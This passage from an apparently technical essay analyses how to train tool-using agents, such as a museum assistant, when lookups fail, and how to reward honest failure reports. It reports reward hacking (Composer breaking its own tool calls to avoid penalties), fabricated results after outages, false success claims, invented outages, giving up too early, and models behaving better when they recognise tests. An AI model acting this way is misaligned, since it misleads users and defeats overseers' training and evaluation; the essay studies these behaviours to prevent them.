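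This test is too lenient if the agent being judged also writes the continuations. An agent that has learned to give up will give up in all ten, making the failure look unavoidable. A stronger model, or a person with the same tools and information, would set a fairer standard.

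## Deciding what to do with the rating

Suppose the evidence shows that the museum's lookup service was down and the agent had no other way to find the hours. The visitor's thumbs down is still in the training data. The trainer can keep the rating, drop the episode, or leave the episode out of the update while still counting its score in the baseline. The trainer can also rerun the episode with a working tool, compare it only with episodes that had the same failure, or ask users about the result and the agent's conduct separately.

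The choice of what to do with the rating affects both whether the agent learns to call the lookup and what it learns to tell the user when the lookup fails. Some corrections fix only the first problem.

### Effects on the decision to call

Dropping an episode has the same effect on the update as replacing its rating with the baseline, b. An episode rated at the baseline has an advantage of 0, so it adds nothing to the update.

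The table applies this to the earlier invented ratings: 0.8 when the lookup works, 0.6 for an answer from memory and 0.1 for a bare failure report. In it, the agent calls the lookup half the time. The push is the number that multiplies p(1 − p) in the average update, and a positive push makes calling more likely. If the lookup never failed, the push would be 0.2.

| Choice | Push when 10% of lookups fail | Push when 40% fail | Main cost |
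|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rating | +0.130 | −0.080 | The agent learns to avoid the tool if failures are common |
| Leave out of the update, count in the baseline | +0.187 | +0.104 | Every remaining episode looks better than it was |
| Drop the episode | +0.189 | +0.150 | The agent learns nothing about coping with failures |
| Compare only with the same failure | +0.189 | +0.150 | The trainer needs many episodes with that failure |
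| Rerun with a working tool | +0.200 | +0.200 | The original user is not there to rate the new result |

Keeping the rating is the simplest choice. It also gives the agent credit when it finds the hours on the museum's website, and no judge can mistakenly excuse the agent's errors. At a 2% failure rate, the push is 0.186, only 7% weaker than with a perfect tool, so correcting for scattered timeouts at that rate may not be worth the effort.

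When the trainer drops failed episodes, the push becomes 0.2 − f × (0.8 − b), where f is the failure rate and b is the average score of the remaining episodes. In this example b never falls below 0.6, so the push stays positive no matter how unreliable the service is. Even if 95 of every 100 lookups failed, the agent would learn to make the call, because the training data would contain only the five that worked.

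The same formula applies when the failed episodes still count in the baseline, but b is then lower. Above a failure rate of about 63%, the ratings again discourage the agent from using the tool. Wu and colleagues used this method for attempts that grew too long. They left these attempts out of the update but kept their scores when normalising the advantages, for statistical robustness. The earlier group of eight museum attempts, with six successes and two timeouts, shows the benefit. If the trainer drops the timeouts entirely, the other six all score 1, their advantages are 0 and the agent learns nothing. If the timeouts count in the baseline, each success gets an advantage of +0.25. But the six successful attempts were no better than the other two, only luckier, so this extra reinforcement partly rewards luck.

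Rerunning the task removes the failure from the comparison. This is practical in simulated training, where a program scores the result, but much harder with live users. The trainer could replay the museum question with a working lookup, but the visitor has gone, so a model would have to predict the visitor's rating.

Comparing failed episodes only with one another gives the same push as dropping them, because each gets its score minus the average for failed episodes, and these differences average to 0. The earlier result that a better baseline can't remove the push against calling doesn't apply here. That result is for baselines that depend only on whether the service was up, which the agent doesn't control. This baseline also depends on whether the agent made the call, since only an agent that calls the lookup can have a failed lookup.

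### Honest reports against invented results

Episodes with the same failure differ mainly in how the agent responded. Suppose the agent only reports the failure after half of its failed lookups and invents a result after the other half. The reports score 0.1, and the fabrications average 0.56 if users notice 30% of them. The baseline for this group is the average score, 0.33, so an honest report gets an advantage of −0.23 and a fabrication gets +0.23.

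With an ordinary baseline of 0.7, both advantages would have been negative, at −0.60 and −0.14. The gap is 0.46 with or without the correction, and it determines the average update to the choice between reporting the failure and inventing a result. The correction therefore leaves fabrication as attractive as before. It stops penalising the agent for calling the tool, but the ratings still favour an invented result over an honest report.

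Some training algorithms would exaggerate the difference. Suppose a group has seven honest reports that each score 0.1 and one unnoticed fabrication that scores 0.8. The fabrication's advantage is about 0.61, but GRPO divides this by the group's standard deviation, which raises it to about 2.6. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a later version of its coding model, says the team left out this division because it greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

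Dropping every episode with an external fault keeps fabrication after an outage out of the training update, so the ratings can't reward it. It also keeps out honest reports of the outage, so an agent that already invents results after 30% of failed lookups would not be trained to stop.

Instead of dropping the whole episode, the trainer can drop only the part that the fault affected, excluding the lookup call from the update and training on everything the agent wrote afterwards. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from Zhipu AI, describes a similar technique for training on example episodes. The team kept mistaken steps in the text but excluded them from the loss, so that the model could learn from the recovery without learning the mistake. With user ratings, this method keeps the rating from affecting the decision to make the call, but the rating still influences whether the agent learns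 to be honest or to fabricate afterwards.

Asking the user two questions may not be enough to make an honest report score higher than a fabrication. The app could ask whether the visitor got the hours and whether the assistant handled the request well, and the trainer could use only the second answer after an outage. Users could then record that the assistant was honest about a broken service. But they can't detect a good fabrication and would probably rate it like a successful lookup. If they believe a fabrication 70% of the time, and rate its conduct 0.8 when they believe it and 0 when they don't, it averages 0.56. An honest report earns more only if users rate its conduct above 0.56, and users who just failed to get an answer may not be that generous.

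The second question would also produce little data. If 2% of 100,000 lookups fail and 5% of users leave a rating, the trainer gets 100 ratings of failed lookups. If half of those users also answer the second question, the trainer gets 50 answers.

### How Composer learned to break its own calls

Jackson and colleagues describe a correction that went wrong during live training at Cursor. Composer often calls tools to read files or run terminal commands, and sometimes it writes a broken call that the software can't carry out. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls. Composer then learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, which meant that it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

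The original rule discarded episodes with invalid calls, even though those calls were agent faults and Composer could produce one at any time. The rule probably seemed reasonable because such an episode provides little evidence of how well the model edits code, and discarding it is easier than deciding how to rate it.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could create the pattern without any planning by the model. They don't say how often the pattern occurred or which baseline they used, so the explanation below is an inference.

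Suppose half of the requests are easy and average a score of 0.9, while the other half are hard and average 0.3. Cursor compares every episode with the average for the whole batch, which is 0.6. A genuine attempt at a hard request then has an average advantage of −0.3, so each update makes attempts like it less likely. Broken calls have no advantage value because they are left out of the update. As genuine attempts at hard requests become less likely, everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls.

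If ε is the probability of a broken call on a hard request, the average push on its log-odds is

ε(1 − ε) × (b − v)

where v is the average score of a genuine attempt. On hard requests, b − v is 0.6 − 0.3, so broken calls become more common although none of them ever earned a reward. On easy requests it is 0.6 − 0.9, so they become rarer. The result is the pattern that Cursor saw, with broken calls concentrated on the tasks where Composer was likely to fail.

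The effect also reinforces itself. Once half of the hard requests end in a broken call, the remaining episodes average 0.7, so the gap on hard requests grows from 0.3 to 0.4. If users get nothing from a broken call, the true average across all requests has fallen from 0.6 to 0.525, even though the higher average in the training data looks like progress.

Cursor could also have caused this by scoring failed tasks below zero with no baseline (b = 0 in the formula). Discarding an episode would still be better than failing, because 0 is higher than a negative score.

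If a broken call counts as a failure, it scores 0. On a hard request, that is 0.3 less than a genuine attempt scores, so training makes broken calls less likely instead of more likely.

### Why a separate baseline for each prompt is only a partial fix

If Cursor had several attempts at each request, it could compare them with one another. The baseline for a hard request would then be about 0.3, the same as the average genuine attempt, so b − v would be 0. On average, training would neither encourage nor discourage broken calls.

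But live users make each request only once, and the code has changed by the time another attempt could start. In simulated training, by contrast, Cursor samples a fixed number of attempts for each prompt and never trains on the same prompt twice, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

A baseline for each prompt also leaves a gap later in the episode, because an agent can still benefit from breaking a call once it sees that the attempt is going badly. Suppose half of the attempts at a hard request reach a point where the tests pass, and these end with an average score of 0.6. In the other half, the tests keep failing and the final score is 0, so the average for the request is 0.3. An agent that breaks a call only after seeing the tests fail gets an advantage of zero instead of −0.3.

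To close that gap, the baseline has to predict the final score from everything that has happened so far. Some algorithms train a second model, called a critic, to do this. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent, describes using a critic partly because summaries and sub-agents split a session into pieces that are hard to compare as a group. A critic needs only one episode per request, which suits live users, but it must be accurate. If it predicts 0.4 in situations where the final score actually averages 0.3, the agent still gains 0.1 by discarding.

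KwaiKAT's critic is also given later turns and the final test results during training. This makes its predictions more accurate, but they could then include differences that should be attributed to the agent's action. For tool failures, it would be safer to give the critic only information about conditions before the agent acted, such as whether the service was up.

### Evidence the agent cannot produce

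Cursor's case suggests a general rule for excluding episodes. Let e be the probability that an action leads the trainer to discard the episode, and v the action's average score otherwise. The action contributes (1 − e) × (v − b) to the comparison. Adding b to every action's total changes nothing, so the agent learns as if the action's score were

(1 − e) × v + e × b

If e is the same for every action, the differences between actions all shrink by the same proportion, which only slows learning. If the agent can raise e, it can replace a bad score with the baseline, which benefits it whenever v is below b. Exclusion should therefore depend on evidence that the agent can't produce.

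An error in the agent's own episode fails this test because the agent can cause one by sending a malformed call. A timeout on a command the agent wrote also fails, because the agent can write a slow command, as does a final message in which the agent blames the service. Scheduled test calls, failures in other sessions and the provider's outage records are much harder for the agent to influence.

The size of the incentive depends on how much control the agent has. Suppose a hard question scores 0.3 and the batch average is 0.6. If the agent can make the trainer discard the episode at will, it gains 0.3. If it can only call a service that fails 2% of the time for reasons unrelated to the agent, it gains 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.006, which is small enough to ignore in most cases.

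However, an agent can seek out genuine failures by making extra calls. If each call has a 2% chance of timing out, 50 calls give a 64% chance of at least one timeout. If the trainer excludes every episode with a timeout, the agent can use extra calls to escape a bad rating. The trainer can prevent this by excluding an episode only when the failure changed its outcome.

An agent that has already seen the lookup time out could also call it again on purpose when a question is hard, to get the episode excluded. For a long outage, the safest approach is to exclude episodes by time instead of by call. If the lookup was down from two until three, the trainer removes every episode with an opening-hours question from that hour, including those in which the agent answered from memory. The agent then has no incentive to call the lookup or avoid it, because neither choice affects whether the episode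 counts. This method discards some good episodes, and it doesn't work for timeouts scattered through the day.

Whatever rule the trainer chooses, the share of excluded episodes is worth plotting against the difficulty of the request. Outages should affect easy and hard requests about equally if both use the same tool, so a share that rises only for hard requests is a sign that the agent has found a way to get its failures excluded.

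### What training teams do with crashes and timeouts

Published training reports mostly deal with a simpler version of this problem, in which the agent works in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and a program scores the result rather than an annoyed user. The sandbox can still crash or stall, just as a lookup service can.

Zhipu AI's approach for coding agents is the closest to the rule above. The team records why each attempt failed and excludes those that failed because the environment collapsed. If more than half of the attempts in a group remain valid, the software repeats some of them to fill the group. Otherwise, it drops the group. A group of eight would need at least five valid attempts to be kept.

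This approach can remove certain tasks from training without anyone noticing. If a task's sandbox crashes in half of its attempts, independently each time, about 64% of its groups of eight would be dropped. The rule also requires the recorded reason to be correct. When a sandbox runs out of memory, it may have failed on its own, or the agent may have started a program that used all the memory.

The KwaiKAT team put considerable work into repairing the sandbox. It had first blamed its training algorithm for frequent crashes and slow progress, and spent a lot of time tuning it. The team then checked early attempts and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Full disks made some sandboxes so slow that 6% to 7% of attempts timed out. In another 6% to 7% of samples, wrong system settings corrupted the test results and effectively reversed the reward. After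 the repairs, each problem affected less than 1%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

This compared training before and after a long series of repairs, so other changes may have contributed. The result also seems to conflict with the controlled experiment by Wu and colleagues, where a 5% failure rate per call did little harm even though it would affect over a third of episodes of typical length. The results probably differ because the failures were of different kinds. Wu and colleagues' agent received a clear error message and could try again, while in KwaiKAT's worst cases a single sandbox fault left the agent with empty replies for about 40 steps. A reversed reward is also worse than a missing one, because it trains the agent to repeat its mistakes.

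KwaiKAT separately penalises calls that fail because of missing or incorrect arguments, whether or not the overall attempt succeeds. This is consistent with Cursor's fix and separates the agent's faults from the sandbox's. The team also deliberately adds temporary command failures and cut-off outputs to some training tasks so that the agent learns to carry on after them.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions by searching the web, and a layer of software meant to keep tool failures from reaching it. The layer limits the rate of calls, stores earlier results, retries after timeouts and switches to a backup search service when the main one fails. The report's reason for the layer is that unreliable services make it nearly impossible to tell whether the agent or its environment caused a bad result.

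For the museum agent, a backup lookup would help visitors as well as training. But if the backup exists only in training, the agent will have had no practice reporting an outage when it first encounters one with a visitor.

### Time limits and length limits

Training teams disagree more about attempts that run out of time or space. The agent has some control over both, so excluding these attempts carries the same kind of risk as discarding Composer's invalid calls.

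*DeepSWE Preview*, which describes another coding agent, sets out a method called compact filtering that excludes from the loss any attempt that reaches the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit. The time limit applies whether the machine was slow or the agent wasted time. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* gives a configuration with a similar filter for overlong attempts and a one-hour time limit for the agent.

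The Tongyi team also excludes some failed attempts, such as those that exceed a length limit before giving an answer. In its early experiments, training on all failed attempts was less stable and could eventually cause the policy to collapse. That is a practical reason to exclude overlong attempts, even though the agent is partly responsible for their length.

Cursor keeps overlong attempts in the update for Composer 2 because it saw no benefit from masking them in small tests. It also cites mixed results from other researchers. In one study, masking improved the accuracy and clarity of answers on short and medium tasks but did little for the longest ones. In another, masking made outputs grow too quickly.

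We would expect this growth in length from the formula for exclusion, because an agent whose attempt is going badly can replace a low score with no score by continuing until it hits the limit. The growth doesn't prove that the models in that study were escaping bad scores, since removing a penalty for long answers would also make answers longer. To help distinguish the two explanations, a trainer can check whether the extra length appears mainly on tasks that the agent usually fails.

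Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports results from a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, which is separate from the training project of the same name. The benchmark's scoring counts an agent's timeouts as failures and excludes errors by the model provider or the infrastructure. This divides the cases by who could have prevented them, which is a better guide than whether the attempt finished. The rule can still be unfair when a slow server makes the agent miss its deadline, so a trainer would want to record how long the agent spent waiting for tools.

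Composer 2's infrastructure offers another option for crashes. It can save a snapshot of the coding environment, including its memory, partway through an attempt, so that training can continue after a fault without restarting a long attempt. This is in effect a shorter rerun, but it requires full control over the environment, which a museum app lacks because its visitor is part of that environment.

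### A combination for live ratings

What to do with the rating depends on how the museum's lookup failed. If timeouts are rare and scattered, the ratings that follow them can stay in the data because they have little effect on the agent's decision to call. After a long outage, removing all the opening-hours questions from that period keeps the ratings from suddenly pushing the agent toward answering from memory. Malformed calls should count against the agent even if the service was down at the time, so that breaking a call never improves its score.

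The trainer can still use the removed episodes to teach the agent how to respond to an outage. Comparing them only with one another keeps the outage from affecting the score, but the user's rating is the wrong measure when the user can't tell a real lookup from an invented one. The score for this part of the training has to come from the tool log, which shows whether a tool returned the opening hours in the agent's final message.

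## Training and testing agents to report failures honestly

A score based on the tool log can reward honest reports, but the trainer must first decide what the agent should do when a tool fails.

### A good response to a failed tool

When the museum lookup times out, the agent should wait a few seconds and retry once, since some timeouts are temporary. Retrying won't help if the error is an expired login. Before repeating a call that changes something, such as a ticket purchase, the agent should check for an existing ticket, because the first purchase may have gone through before the timeout.

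If the retry fails, the agent should look for another source, then say what failed and where the substitute came from. For example, it could write, "The opening-hours service timed out twice, so I checked the museum's website. It lists 10:00 to 17:00 on Mondays but doesn't mention today's public holiday." If the website is down too, the agent could write, "I couldn't reach the opening-hours service or the museum's website. From memory, the museum closes at 17:00 on Mondays, but I couldn't check that for today."

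Either message gives the visitor a reason to phone the museum before setting out. A trainer can also check the messages against the log, which should show two timeouts, an attempt to open the website and, for the first message, a page listing those hours.

### OpenAI's training with broken tools

OpenAI used training of this kind for gpt-5-thinking, which it released in August 2025. Its earlier models had invented information when a tool such as the web browser was unreliable. To reproduce the problem, OpenAI gave the model tasks that required a tool, then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. It rewarded the model for admitting it could not complete the task.

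The training also included coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access, and requests that lacked something essential, such as a question about an image the user had not attached. OpenAI does not publish the size of the reward or the proportion of impossible tasks, although both affect what a model learns.

The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, including later results from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). All the GPT-5 models in the table are the reasoning versions.

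| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks with obstacles | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 87% (formats not separated) | 9% (formats not separated) | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

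The drop from o3 to GPT-5 is large, and it appeared for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tasks. However, these tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

Results from Guo and colleagues also suggest that the training carried over unevenly. In their benchmark, GPT-5 was honest about nonexistent files but often hid that its reading tools were broken, and it failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. Their tasks and judging rules differ from OpenAI's, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, an agent trained with only a broken museum lookup may not be honest about a broken ticket service.

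### How the scores changed in later models

The broken-browsing score hardly changed after GPT-5, while the coding and missing-image scores got worse. OpenAI attributes part of the rise in coding deception to tasks that did not match the code the model was working on. GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing codebase from scratch, which OpenAI calls arguably benign because the model was trying in good faith.

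The missing-image results are more worrying for products that need answers in a fixed format. Some prompts set a strict format, such as replying only with an integer. GPT-5.1 invented answers equally often with strict and flexible formats, but GPT-5.2 invented them much more often with strict ones. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of reporting the missing image when the two conflicted. A museum app can avoid this conflict by accepting "unavailable" wherever it accepts a closing time.

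A broken-tool test isn't enough on its own. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than GPT-5 with broken browsing, yet in real conversations OpenAI's monitor flagged more than three times as many responses from GPT-5.1 as from GPT-5. Differences in the traffic samples may explain some of this. Calculator hacking may also have contributed, and a broken-tool test can't reveal it because it occurs when the browser is working.

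In the deception sections of the 2026 cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied on the simulated continuations of real conversations described earlier, mainly to look for large regressions, instead of continuing the broken-browsing series. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some rates of misaligned behaviour were higher than for GPT-5.4 and others were lower. The rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise, though OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms.

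OpenAI ran a similar test on coding agents, using simulated tool replies. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways. It more often acted as though existing work was its own.

The GPT-5.5 card also includes tests by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception. On an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It showed no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. The programming task involved no tool outage, but the results show that honesty about failure can get worse from one model to the next, even at a company that has trained for it.

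### Teaching recovery by example

Vuddanti and colleagues' PALADIN method teaches recovery with examples instead of rewards. They took recorded tool-use episodes, added failures of seven types and cut each episode off where the failure occurred. GPT-5 then wrote a better continuation, which could include a retry, a different tool or an orderly stop. Training gave extra weight to the text after a "Recovery" label.

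The models could also look up stored failures and the matching recovery strategies while they worked. Vuddanti and colleagues measured how often the models falsely claimed success after a failure, with and without this help.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful episodes only | PALADIN | PALADIN without stored failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.0% | 31.6% | 17.5% | 34.9% |
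| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43.5% | 32.1% | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 39.8% | 19.2% | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 42.6% |

Without the stored failures, three of the four PALADIN models made more false claims than models trained only on successful episodes. Training on the repaired examples still made Gemma recover more often, so recovery and honesty did not improve together. The advice given at the moment of failure seems to have mattered more for honesty than the training did.

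The test may have favoured PALADIN, because the grading guidelines listed expected recovery strategies and the models could look up such strategies. Vuddanti and colleagues also report strong results on unfamiliar errors, but nearly all the rates they quote for these errors match those in the main test, so the results are weak evidence that the method generalises.

Examples can still be useful before training with rewards, because rewards can't reinforce honest reports if the agent never writes one. Training the agent on a few hundred episodes that end in an honest report would make it more likely that at least one of its attempts gets the better score.

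Limiting retries may require a separate penalty. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated customer service for a shop, subtracting 0.15 for each consecutive identical tool call. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, repeating a call is worthwhile only when it has more than a 15% chance of success. This penalty would discourage even the first retry in the earlier example with mostly permanent outages, where that retry had a 10% chance of success. A trainer who wants one retry after a timeout should exempt it and penalise only later repeats.

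Wang and colleagues also had a language model analyse failed attempts and write new tasks that targeted the same weaknesses. Training on these tasks raised the success rate of a model already trained on example episodes from 74.3% to 78.1%, while reinforcement learning on general tasks lowered it to 68.1%. They measured task success, not honesty, but a trainer could use the same method to create more tasks around failures that the agent tends to hide.

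### Asking the agent to be honest

Telling an agent not to guess and to report problems takes much less work than training it, but when Guo and colleagues gave agents these instructions, at least a quarter of each model's runs still lacked an honest report. They describe the effect as limited and recommend training agents to make their final reports match what happened.

The instruction was tested only on tasks that involved reading files, so it may not stop an agent from inventing a file it was supposed to download. If 2% of 100,000 museum lookups fail and the agent hides 30% of the failures, 600 visitors still get a misleading answer.

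The instruction could also help produce training data. The trainer would run the agent with the instruction, keep the episodes where the log confirms that the report was honest, and train the agent to write the same reports without the instruction.

### Giving up too early

An agent that earns a reward for admitting failure may stop trying. Suppose that success earns 1, an honest admission earns a, and further effort has a cost c and succeeds with probability s. If the agent can still admit failure after a further attempt, that attempt is worthwhile when

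s × (1 − a) > c

If another attempt has a 20% chance of success and carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent should keep trying when admitting failure earns 0.5, because the expected gain of 0.1 exceeds the penalty. If admitting failure earns 0.9, the expected gain is only 0.02, so the agent does better by giving up.

The reward for admitting a failure must also be higher than the average reward for inventing a result. If a check against the log catches 90% of fabrications and scores them 0, and the rest score 1, fabrication averages 0.1. Scoring an admission at 0.5 puts it well above that average and still leaves the agent a good reason to look for the hours on the museum's website.

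There is little direct evidence on whether OpenAI's training made its models give up too soon. The AbstentionBench result counts correct refusals but doesn't show how often the model declined questions it could have answered. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, are more informative. Without web access, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. The newer model apparently declined about half of the questions, yet its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. That is encouraging, but the test measures recall from memory, and the two models differ in many other ways.

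The *AgentRobustBench* tests showed that agents also give up without any reward for it. Rewarding agents for admitting failure could make this worse, so the museum agent should also practise on temporary failures and on outages where the website still works. There, admitting failure early should score lower than finding the opening hours.

### Claiming failures that did not happen

If training rewards an agent for admitting failure on any difficult question, the agent can benefit from saying that a working service was down. No published experiment seems to have tested whether training on broken tools causes such false reports. But Kraishan's fault-free trials showed that they already occur without such training.

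A trainer can remove most of the benefit of inventing failures by checking each claim against the log. An agent that reports a timeout should get no credit unless the log shows one. The failure must also have an external cause to earn credit, because an agent could cause a real error by sending a malformed call, as Composer learned to do.

The proportion of broken tools in training also matters. Suppose the lookup returns an empty reply in 80% of outages and in 10% of ordinary cases, because the museum hasn't published its hours. If half of the training episodes have an outage, an empty reply means an outage 89% of the time. If only 2% of visitors' lookups meet an outage, an empty reply means an outage 14% of the time. An agent that has learned to announce an outage after every empty reply would therefore usually be wrong with visitors.

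The agent can avoid this error by reporting only what it knows, for example that the service returned no hours. Training should also include many episodes in which the lookup works, though some replies are slow or empty, and the agent loses points for any claim of an outage.

### Behaving well only during tests

A tool that fails in every episode may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. If the agent is more honest when it recognises a test, the results will overstate its honesty with real users.

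There is growing evidence that models recognise tests. In Apollo Research results published by OpenAI, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples contained at least moderate signs that the model knew it was in an alignment test, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex. In one test, the share was 52% when GPT-5.5 had a reason to score badly on purpose and zero when it had none. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly despite that incentive, but it may have done so partly because it recognised the test.

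These measurements depend on how researchers define awareness. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes changing its grading instructions to distinguish awareness of a grader from awareness of an alignment test. Apollo also adopted a stricter definition of deception for the impossible programming task, so earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

Suppose the museum agent discloses 90% of failures in a test, recognises the test in 22.1% of episodes and is always honest when it recognises it. Its disclosure rate in the other episodes is then about 87%. If it recognises the test in 60% of episodes but seldom says so, the rate in the others is 75%. Written signs of awareness therefore can't rule out a large difference between disclosure in the test and in real use.

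OpenAI's tool simulator makes tests harder to recognise because each one begins with real work. When GPT-5.4 tried to tell the original record from the simulated continuation, it chose the original 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, though a more capable model might do better.

The most direct check for the museum agent is to compare how it reports injected failures with how it reports real outages. If 10,000 visitors use the lookup in a day and 2% of calls fail, the log will contain about 200 real failures. If the agent discloses 90% of failures in tests but only 75% of similar real failures, it may be recognising the tests, or the tests may be too easy.

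### A test with two copies

The three-copy experiment described earlier would show whether an agent learns to avoid a tool because of outages. To find out whether correcting the ratings helps, a trainer needs to train two copies of the same starting model on the same recorded episodes and ratings, applying the fault correction to only one. If the copies trained on live users, they would soon behave differently and collect different ratings.

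After training, both copies answer the same new questions while the software makes 0%, 5%, 10% or 30% of lookups fail. Some failures should end after one retry, and others should last for the whole episode. The museum's website should be available in half of the episodes. The test should also include a type of failure that was not in either copy's training, such as a reply with last year's hours.

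| Measure | How to count it | Sign that the uncorrected ratings did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call rate | Share of questions with at least one lookup | The uncorrected copy calls less, even when the lookup always works |
| Retries per failure | Repeated calls divided by the number of episodes with a failed lookup | The uncorrected copy repeats calls more during long outages |
| Success | Share of answers that match a verified list of opening hours | The uncorrected copy gives more wrong hours |
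| Disclosure | Share of episodes with a failed lookup in which the final message reports the failure | The uncorrected copy hides more failures |

The success rate can also expose guessing. If 30% of lookups fail for the whole episode and the agent has no other source, it can look up the hours for at most 70% of the questions. A score of 78% would mean some correct answers came from memory, and the trainer should check whether the agent said so.

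The starting model should take the same test, because the corrected and uncorrected copies could both disclose fewer failures than it does without differing from each other. This could happen if the correction compares outage episodes only with one another, which may restore the tool-call rate but leave fabrication as rewarding as before. If the corrected copy also receives a separate reward for honest reports, a third copy with the correction but without that reward would show which change helped.

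To detect a fall in disclosure from 90% to 80%, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level, the number of failed lookups needed for each copy is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 199

Here 0.85 is the average of the two disclosure rates, and 0.1 is the difference between them. The trainer needs 199 failures per copy, so if every question leads to one lookup, the number of questions needed depends on how often lookups fail.

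| Injected failure rate | Failures in 1,000 questions | Questions needed per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 3,980 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,990 |
| 30% | 300 | 664 |

An agent that avoids the lookup will meet fewer failures, perhaps only on certain kinds of question. The trainer can avoid both problems by starting each copy from the same 199 recorded episodes, cut off just after a failed call. Measuring disclosure this way takes far fewer resources, but the trainer still needs the full test to measure the tool-call rate.

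If the trainer compares disclosure separately at all three failure rates and adjusts for the extra comparisons, each comparison needs about 266 failures per copy, up from 199. A judge that misses 5% of honest reports and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest would shrink the apparent difference from ten points to nine, raising the original 199 to about 290. Each version also needs several training runs, as in the three-copy experiment.

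The episodes with no injected failures show whether the agent claims failures that did not happen. If a copy of the agent makes no such false claims in 300 of these episodes, the trainer can be about 95% confident that its true rate of false claims is below 1%.
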